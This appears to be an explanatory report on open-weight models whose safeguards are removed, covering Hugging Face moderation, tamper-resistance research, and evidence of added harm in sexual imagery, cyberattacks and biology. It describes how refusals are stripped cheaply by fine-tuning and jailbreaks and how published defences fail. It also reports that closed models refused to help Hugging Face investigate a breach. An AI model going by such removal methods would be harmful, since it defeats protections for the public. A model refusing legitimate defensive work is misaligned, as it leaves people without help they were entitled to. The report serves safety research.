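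According to ConductAtlas, uploaders to Hugging Face must take appropriate steps, before they publish anything, to reduce the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content or close an account if someone breaks the rules.

The policy does not ban models just for being uncensored. A model that answers every question could write malware, but its maker may not have designed it to. The rules on real people are also open to dispute. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented, and conclude that every model of a real person probably broke it. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that the policy did not explicitly forbid such models. The current policy is dated 10 April 2025, so Hawkins and colleagues may have read an older version.

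In practice, Hugging Face seems to act mainly when someone complains. After the re-uploads from Civitai, journalists working on Transformer's article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company links to models that plainly broke the rules, including one that made sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some but left others online, and it did not close the accounts of the people who had uploaded the most. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

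Hugging Face has treated models for cyberattacks similarly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose title advertised it for offensive cyber operations. But in November the same uploader still had another uncensored version of GLM-5.3 on the site, which by the uploader's account refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

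The way makers advertise their models does not fully explain Hugging Face's decisions. Only the first of the two models was advertised for a forbidden purpose, but Stokel-Walker also found another GLM-5.3 derivative still online that was described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed to have generated working ransomware with it. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

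Judging a model by its advertising alone also has a weakness, because an uploader can change the title without changing the weights. GitHub applies a broader test to tools that make sexual images without consent, considering a project's configuration, its documentation, its links to outside sites and the help its maintainers give. This should make the rule harder to evade with a bland name, but it requires more work from moderators.

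### The case for publishing uncensored models

People who publish these models, or the tools for making them, generally deny that they are producing weapons. The developer of the one-command program calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same investigation.

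This argument has some merit, because a security specialist may have to write an attack to find out whether a flaw is exploitable, and a model that still refuses some requests may decline to help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who otherwise criticises the trade, accepts that unrestricted models are useful to defenders. The 10a Labs figures are also consistent with much innocent use, since GPT-5 classed three quarters of the applications as ambiguous.

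But those figures can't show that research accounts for most of the demand. Download counts don't record what people do with a model, and someone who builds a fraud tool has less reason to publish the code than someone who builds a chatbot. The requests AI Forensics collected are more direct evidence of demand, and most were for sexual images. But they concern image tools, so they are a poor guide to why people download uncensored language models.

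Publishers can also argue that takedowns achieve little because removing refusals is so easy that anyone who wants an uncensored model can make one. Woodward replies that determined criminals could do it themselves, but mass distribution makes the result available to everyone else too. The popularity of ready-made copies supports him, since fewer people would ask a stranger to compress an uncensored model for them if making one were no trouble. His argument will weaken if the tools for removing refusals become as easy to use as the downloads.

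Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made possible the most popular removal method, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

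### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, reports that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require developers to use its chips.

The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. This competition review won't determine which models the site removes. The purchase was still incomplete on 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected to finish it in the first half of 2027.

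## Can a model be built to resist modification?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a developer that wants a safeguard to last has to build it into the weights before release. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove, even if removal is still possible. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removing them too much trouble.

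Modifying a model takes computing time, suitable training data and the skill to use them. Researchers often report only the number of training steps. In each step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once.

Making a model more resistant to tampering is useful only up to a point. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that nobody will spend a large fraction of a model's original training cost on tampering with it, because for that money they could train their own model without safeguards. For a leading model, that limit is in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Qi, Lermen and their colleagues removed refusals for between twenty cents and $200, so a defence could fall far short of the limit and still be a great improvement.

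### What a fair test has to include

Someone who fails to remove a safeguard one way can try another, so a fair test has to include many kinds of modification, such as full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in other languages and direct changes to the model's activations. The tester also has to vary the settings for each kind, such as how far a training step moves the weights, because an attack that fails with one setting may succeed with another.

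The test must also check that the model is still useful, both before and after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model extremely resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. An attacker can also ruin a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to be as harmful as possible, with no limit on the damage to its abilities. It scored as very harmful, but its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59 to 18 per cent, which would make it a poor assistant even for a criminal.

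### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a subject from a finished model. A much-studied method, RMU, uses one collection of text about the subject to be forgotten and another about other subjects. For text from the first collection, the training pushes the model's activations towards a random direction, which disrupts how later layers process them, and for text from the second, it keeps the activations close to their original values. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for harmful text towards a direction at right angles to their original one.

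These methods work well until someone fine-tunes the model. Tamirisa and colleagues applied several defences to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, then attacked each version with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them lasting 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25. The biosecurity questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for testing dangerous knowledge. LLMU is another unlearning method, and TAR is the defence that Tamirisa and colleagues developed.

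| Defence | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The two unlearning methods brought the model's performance close to guessing, and fine-tuning then restored most of what it had lost. The knowledge had probably stayed in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one explanation, that standard unlearning can leave the weights in a state where a small change can reverse the effect.

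Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard even when the training text isn't about the forgotten subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the protected model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia text. A firm could therefore undo this kind of safeguard by accident, as it can with refusals.

### Training against simulated tampering

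TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The software then simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for 64 steps. It measures how much the attack achieved, restores the pre-attack weights, and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. For the safeguard against dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times, varying the data used in the simulated attacks.

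Without a second aim, this procedure could simply wreck the model. So the training looks for weights w that minimise

a × (average of D(attack(w)) over the simulated attacks) + b × H(w)

Here attack(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. D is a penalty that is high when the attack succeeds, and H is a penalty for getting worse at harmless text. The numbers a and b set how much D and H count, so a developer can trade usefulness for resistance by raising a.

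Tamirisa and colleagues got much better results when they trained a model to be uncertain about its next word after a simulated attack than when they trained it to make the attacker's error as large as possible. Rewarding uncertainty impeded the simulated attacker from the first step to the last. When they maximized the error instead, it was enormous for the first few steps and then fell quickly, so an attacker only had to keep going.

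In their tests, TAR held accuracy on biosecurity questions to 35.2 per cent after an attack, and accuracy on chemical and cybersecurity questions was even closer to guessing. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Some LoRA attacks and some unusual settings still defeated the defence, which suggests that it depended on the attacks used in training.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the same Llama model with ordinary refusal training.

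### TamperBench

Researchers who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Hossain and colleagues, a group led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, built TamperBench to test many models against the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had strengthened with different defences, including TAR.

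Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Six were deliberately harmful fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in several languages, and three methods that combine harmful examples with jailbreak techniques. One changed the model's internal representations while it was running, and the last two were fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, a program ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result from the trials in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on the general-knowledge test.

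The harm score ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every one of the 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack was one of the three that used jailbreak techniques, but plain fine-tuning was almost as effective on average.

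TAR limited the damage most, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Less than a third of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a loss for a model that was still highly harmful after an attack. The result is less surprising given that TamperBench measured refusals, where TAR had been weak in its inventors' own tests.

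Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models each. Most barely changed the average result of the harmful attacks. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences might therefore help a firm whose data contain a few bad examples, even if they hardly slow down someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

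In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, study leader Saad Hossain says today's defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe. The evidence supports him on refusals in small models. It is more limited for large models, because the researchers ran only preliminary tests on two, with 32 and 70 billion weights. Both were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families, or easier. All of the models tested come from families that newer ones have since surpassed. A defence designed for a current model might do better, but nothing in the results suggests that size or newness helps by itself.

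### Claimed and tested resistance

TamperBench's results are consistent with a wider review by Casper and colleagues of research on defences added after pre-training. They found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

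Hossain and colleagues restate this as thousands of steps claimed and several hundred confirmed. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because a step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, which is within the range that inventors claim. But a difference in counting can't explain why so many defences failed in TamperBench. A likelier reason is that inventors train and test against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders then try different ones.

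### Leaving dangerous material out

TamperBench covered only defences that make a model refuse. It did not include models that had never learned the dangerous material, which have given the best results so far.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two stages. A simple program first searched for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92 per cent of the main training text had fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then assessed whether each remaining document was actually about the subject. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

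The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. For the main training text, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list had flagged, 8.4 per cent of the total. Those documents must have included a lot of harmless biology. They used the classifier only in the final phase of training, and only for some models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text and found no loss of ability in other subjects.

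The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times as much as the defences added after pre-training could withstand. Training on encyclopedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computation.

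They also compared filtering with RMU. Restoring the largest models' medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after the finer filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after whole-document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* also tested whole-document filtering and reported a far larger, tenfold advantage. The two studies used different models and subjects and compared filtering with different defences, so filtering may be a much stronger safeguard in some cases than in others.

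### How much it costs to put the knowledge back

An attack of ten thousand steps took roughly ten hours on a single advanced chip, which costs about $50 at current rental prices. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues had reported. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

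O'Brien and colleagues concede much of this, saying that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. They put more hope in the cost of the data. The texts they used in their attacks are fairly harmless, yet they belong to a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Really dangerous material might be harder to assemble, since only an expert could recognise it.

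The main difference between filtering training data and training a model to refuse is that an attacker has to supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks, whereas a model that has lost its refusals already contains it. How well filtering works therefore depends on how hard that knowledge is to get.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of the kind biologists use to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others. But most of the missing sequences are easy to get from public databases. Fine-tuning on them restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

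The cost rose with model size, starting at about $15 for a model with 650 million weights. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they are extrapolating far from small ones, and the evidence conflicts. They found that larger models needed more data, in proportion to their original training, to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less.

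### The result from OpenAI's open-weight model

Reducing the biology data seems to have done little in the best-documented case of a leading open-weight model. OpenAI filtered out hazardous text for gpt-oss-120b and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests.

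Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering can fail if a developer does it badly. However, the comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the data. Half of the biology papers is still a great many, and the same fact usually appears in more than one. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, discarded every document with two suspicious terms. The results are therefore compatible, but they suggest that a developer has to discard a lot of ordinary science for filtering to work. A company that wants its model to be good at biology will be reluctant to do that.

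### Supplying the knowledge at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with the question, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, so combining the two methods helped. But none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

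This matters more as models gain the ability to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model. That is partly right, but a person may find a paper and not understand it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than beginners, and suspect that a model trained on the subject would also search better than one that wasn't. If so, filtering the training data would still make a model less helpful to an attacker with web access. They know of no study that has tested this in large models.

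### Why filtering suits some harms better than others

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for specialist science but not for toxic language because specialist science depends on knowledge, while toxicity is a tendency. A precise fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily infer it from the rest. But a model trained on ordinary language already has the words for an insult, and a handful of examples can teach it to use them.

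In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training, perhaps because a model needs to see such language to recognise it.

Sexual images are probably more like rudeness than virology, in that a model can easily learn to produce them even if they were filtered out of its training data. An image model learns what bodies, skin and faces look like from harmless pictures, so leaving out pornography removes only part of what it needs to make sexual images. The missing pictures are also easy to find. If 20 pictures can be enough to teach a model a celebrity's face, adding nudity may not take many more. Filtering could still keep a model from producing such images for people who don't modify it, but it would do little to hinder those who do.

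Hacking is harder to classify because it takes specialist knowledge, but defenders need almost all of the same knowledge to find and fix flaws. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay losing control of the model, since none of these methods offers lasting protection. In a staged release, it first offers the model to a small group of testers or through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this as a way to discover unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before the weights are released.

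A developer can use the first stage to find out how people would tamper with the model. For example, it could sell fine-tuning as a service without restricting the training data, because screening the data would hide the misuse the developer wants to see. It can also attack its own model, as OpenAI did in 2025.

Some technical methods fall between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed, but none is ready for general use. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody can run the whole model without the server. This slows the model down, because data have to travel to and from the server for every word it produces. Attackers have also reconstructed small hidden portions of models, and researchers don't yet know how much a developer would have to keep back to prevent this. A developer could instead encrypt the model so that it runs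 only on approved inputs, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth of the size of a large open-weight model.

A staged release gives the developer time to change plans before the weights are public. If testers strip out the safeguards in the first month, the developer can still retrain the model or decide to keep it closed. Staging does not by itself make the weights harder to modify once they are public.

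## How much harm do modified models add?

Removing a model's safeguards matters only if it helps someone do harm that they could not have done anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added harm marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

The second term is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had not released the model. It has to account for what people can already get from search engines, closed models they trick into complying, and open-weight models already public. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no harm, because many websites already explain it.

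How much harm a modified model adds depends on whether the comparison is with the original model as its developer released it or with no release at all. If the original already answers harmful requests, removing its refusals adds little harm, even if releasing the model added a lot.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of what models can do. Evidence of actual harm is much scarcer and mostly concerns sexual imagery.

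### Sexual imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find child sexual abuse material and get it removed, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse online in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count includes only videos the charity's analysts found, and video generators improved greatly over that period, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from modified open models.

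The evidence linking those models to the harm comes mainly from the offenders' discussions. In 2023 the charity studied a dark-web forum and found that people there were running openly available image generators on their own computers, including versions fine-tuned to depict particular children.

A search engine can lead someone to existing abuse material but can't produce a new picture of a particular child. Photo-editing software can, but it takes time and skill. A modified image model does it quickly and privately, with no account for a company to close, so the added harm is large compared with either alternative.

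Modified models add less harm when measured against commercial products that have weak safeguards. Nobody had modified Grok when it produced thousands of sexualised images an hour in January 2026, and most of the popular open image models that AI Forensics tested accepted requests for such images without modification. Fine-tuning probably adds most when the user wants a recognisable likeness of a particular person.

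### Government tests of GLM-5.2

For cyberattacks, by contrast, there are many tests but few confirmed cases. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with older closed models from Anthropic on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

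GLM-5.2 would have added little for an attacker who could freely use the better closed models already on sale. Most attackers can't, because the public versions of those models have filters and account monitoring. How much GLM-5.2 adds therefore depends largely on how well those safeguards work and how weak its own are.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results on the second point. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The testers also gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into or take over a program) but mentioned no malicious purpose, and it never refused.

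An attacker could thus get a lot of help from the original model just by not mentioning a crime. Removing the refusals would mainly help people who want to state their purpose openly. CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Price may matter too. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of the network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with either Opus model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but more attempts may not help if the model reliably gets stuck halfway.

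### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company judged the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. People who download the model get only the last of these safeguards.

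*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. The delay gave the partners a two-week head start but did not change what anyone could do with the model afterwards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over that.

Anthropic's researchers tested the released GLM-5.3 model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious attackers can do.

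Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected defenders.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so its findings need support from others, and two other organizations have provided some. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's score for writing exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

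A test by the security firm Irregular suggests clearer limits on what open models can do. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack, so a model can nearly match Mythos Preview at writing exploits and still be unreliable at carrying out whole attacks.

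### Attacks outside the laboratory

Confirmed attacks with these models are hard to find. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. But victims may take longer than a month to discover a break-in. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used, since a model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any AI company.

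Axios mentions one real attack. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model through a series of steps, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. So although the case is good evidence that attackers use AI, it tells us little about modified open-weight models.

Forecasts predict much more harm than has been documented. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no single task holds criminals back, so they would gain most from a private model that helps with many tasks at once. He expects that one person will be able to manage a team of hacking agents through a whole break-in. The tests make this plausible for poorly defended networks, but they aren't evidence that it is happening. Neither are the applications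 that 10a Labs classed as malicious, since few people seem to use them.

### Small additions that accumulate

If each company measures marginal risk by comparing its new model only with the best open model available, each may truthfully say that its model adds little risk. But after ten releases the total added risk could be large, and no company's assessment would include it.

The summer of 2026 allows a rough test of this objection. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July, the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model then due for open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts its score on a test of exploit-building at 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. In the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. GLM-5.3 followed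 in August.

Kimi K3's gain looks modest on average, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack. An attacker who gets stuck at step 11 may come away with nothing useful, while one who reaches the end controls the network. Suppose an attack needs 32 successes in a row, and the model has the same chance of success at every step:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
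|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

These figures are only an illustration, because real attackers can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But they show how a few releases that each improve a model slightly could together turn an attack that almost never works into one that works half the time. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

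The objection is sound, but marginal risk is still a useful measure. For a company deciding whether to publish one model, the latest open models are the right comparison, because they would remain available even if the company withheld the new one. A government writing a rule for all future releases needs a fixed comparison, such as what anyone could download on a particular date, because otherwise every release would make the next one look safer.

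People also use the same reasoning to argue against restrictions on closed models. In June the security writer Tom Uren (2026) argued that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. This was premature, because GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's exploit-building test and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. GLM-5.3 made the argument much stronger.

### Biology

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case test of its own open-weight model, an early attempt to measure marginal risk in biology. The company found that the model added little, if anything, to what other open models could do, and according to Wallace and colleagues, this finding contributed to its decision to publish the model.

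That result is weak evidence about today's stronger models, but it shows how harm can accumulate, since each later developer could report a similarly small addition.

More recent tests cover newer models but are narrower. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered far more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and someone without training may not notice when a detailed answer is wrong.

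In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Dual-use tasks have both peaceful and harmful purposes, so refusing them would sometimes be a mistake.

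Neither test fully replaces OpenAI's, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and did not train it to be as dangerous as possible, as a determined attacker might. But removing the refusals may matter less for GLM-5.2 than it did for OpenAI's model, since GLM-5.2 already answered so much.

All of this evidence comes from tests. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists as yet to happen, and makes nine testable predictions about the first one. The lack of an attack so far is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks are rare with or without AI. Even a large increase in a very small yearly risk could go unnoticed for a long time.

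### How far open models lag behind

How much harm an open-weight model adds also depends on when it is released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the best open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day each day since.

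In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reaches that estimate from GLM-5.3's results. Different tests give quite different answers:

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
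| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The two cybersecurity figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI's own figures suggest the lag had been shrinking from a range of 6–10 months for open models released in most of 2025.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 tests, open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or similar ones, without meaning to cheat. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

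### What defenders can do with the time

For a few months, defenders can use a strong closed model to find flaws before attackers have an equally good one without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report, for example, that defenders with access to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and that models with similar abilities had reached the public within five months.

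But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Firefox is an open-source browser, so its developers may publish a fix in the code before the update reaches users. Anyone can then study the change to find the flaw. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do this with a model that is months behind the best, because the published fix makes the flaw much easier to find. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users would help more here than making attackers' models lag further behind the best.

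An attacker also needs only a model that is good enough for the target. A hospital running software with old, unrepaired flaws is no safer because a closed model is six months ahead of the attacker's. Small organisations may have neither access to the restricted models nor the staff to act on the flaws those models find.

For other harms, there may be nothing to repair. People can't change their faces to protect themselves from sexual deepfakes, and the image models needed to make such deepfakes are already public. In biology, a few months might be enough to tighten some checks on dangerous materials, but it is very little time to develop a vaccine.

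### Misuse of closed models and legitimate use of open ones

People misuse closed models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to the revelation in September 2026 that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Anthropic has also published accounts of hackers using Claude, including in what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign.

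These cases reduce the marginal risk of open models, because some of the harm would happen without those models. Some marginal risk remains, because a closed model's developer can stop the misuse it detects, but nobody can do that for a model on a private computer. The public also hears about more misuse of closed models partly because their developers can detect it, so comparing reported cases would make open models look safer than they are.

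The benefits of unrestricted models should be weighed against their harms. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux operating system. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to anyone else, and that some safety research, including its own, is possible only with access to the weights.

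Closed models' safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, leading American models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. This case supports publishing capable models with fewer refusals. It is weaker support for removing the refusals that remain, because Hugging Face mentions using only GLM-5.2, not an uncensored copy.

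## What the law asks of model developers, and where it stops

Most laws on AI models place duties on the company that trains and first releases a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the rules on open-weight models in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly. The EU's rules include a detailed test for when someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties, but hardly anyone who removes a model's refusals would meet it.

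### Duties of every model provider in the EU

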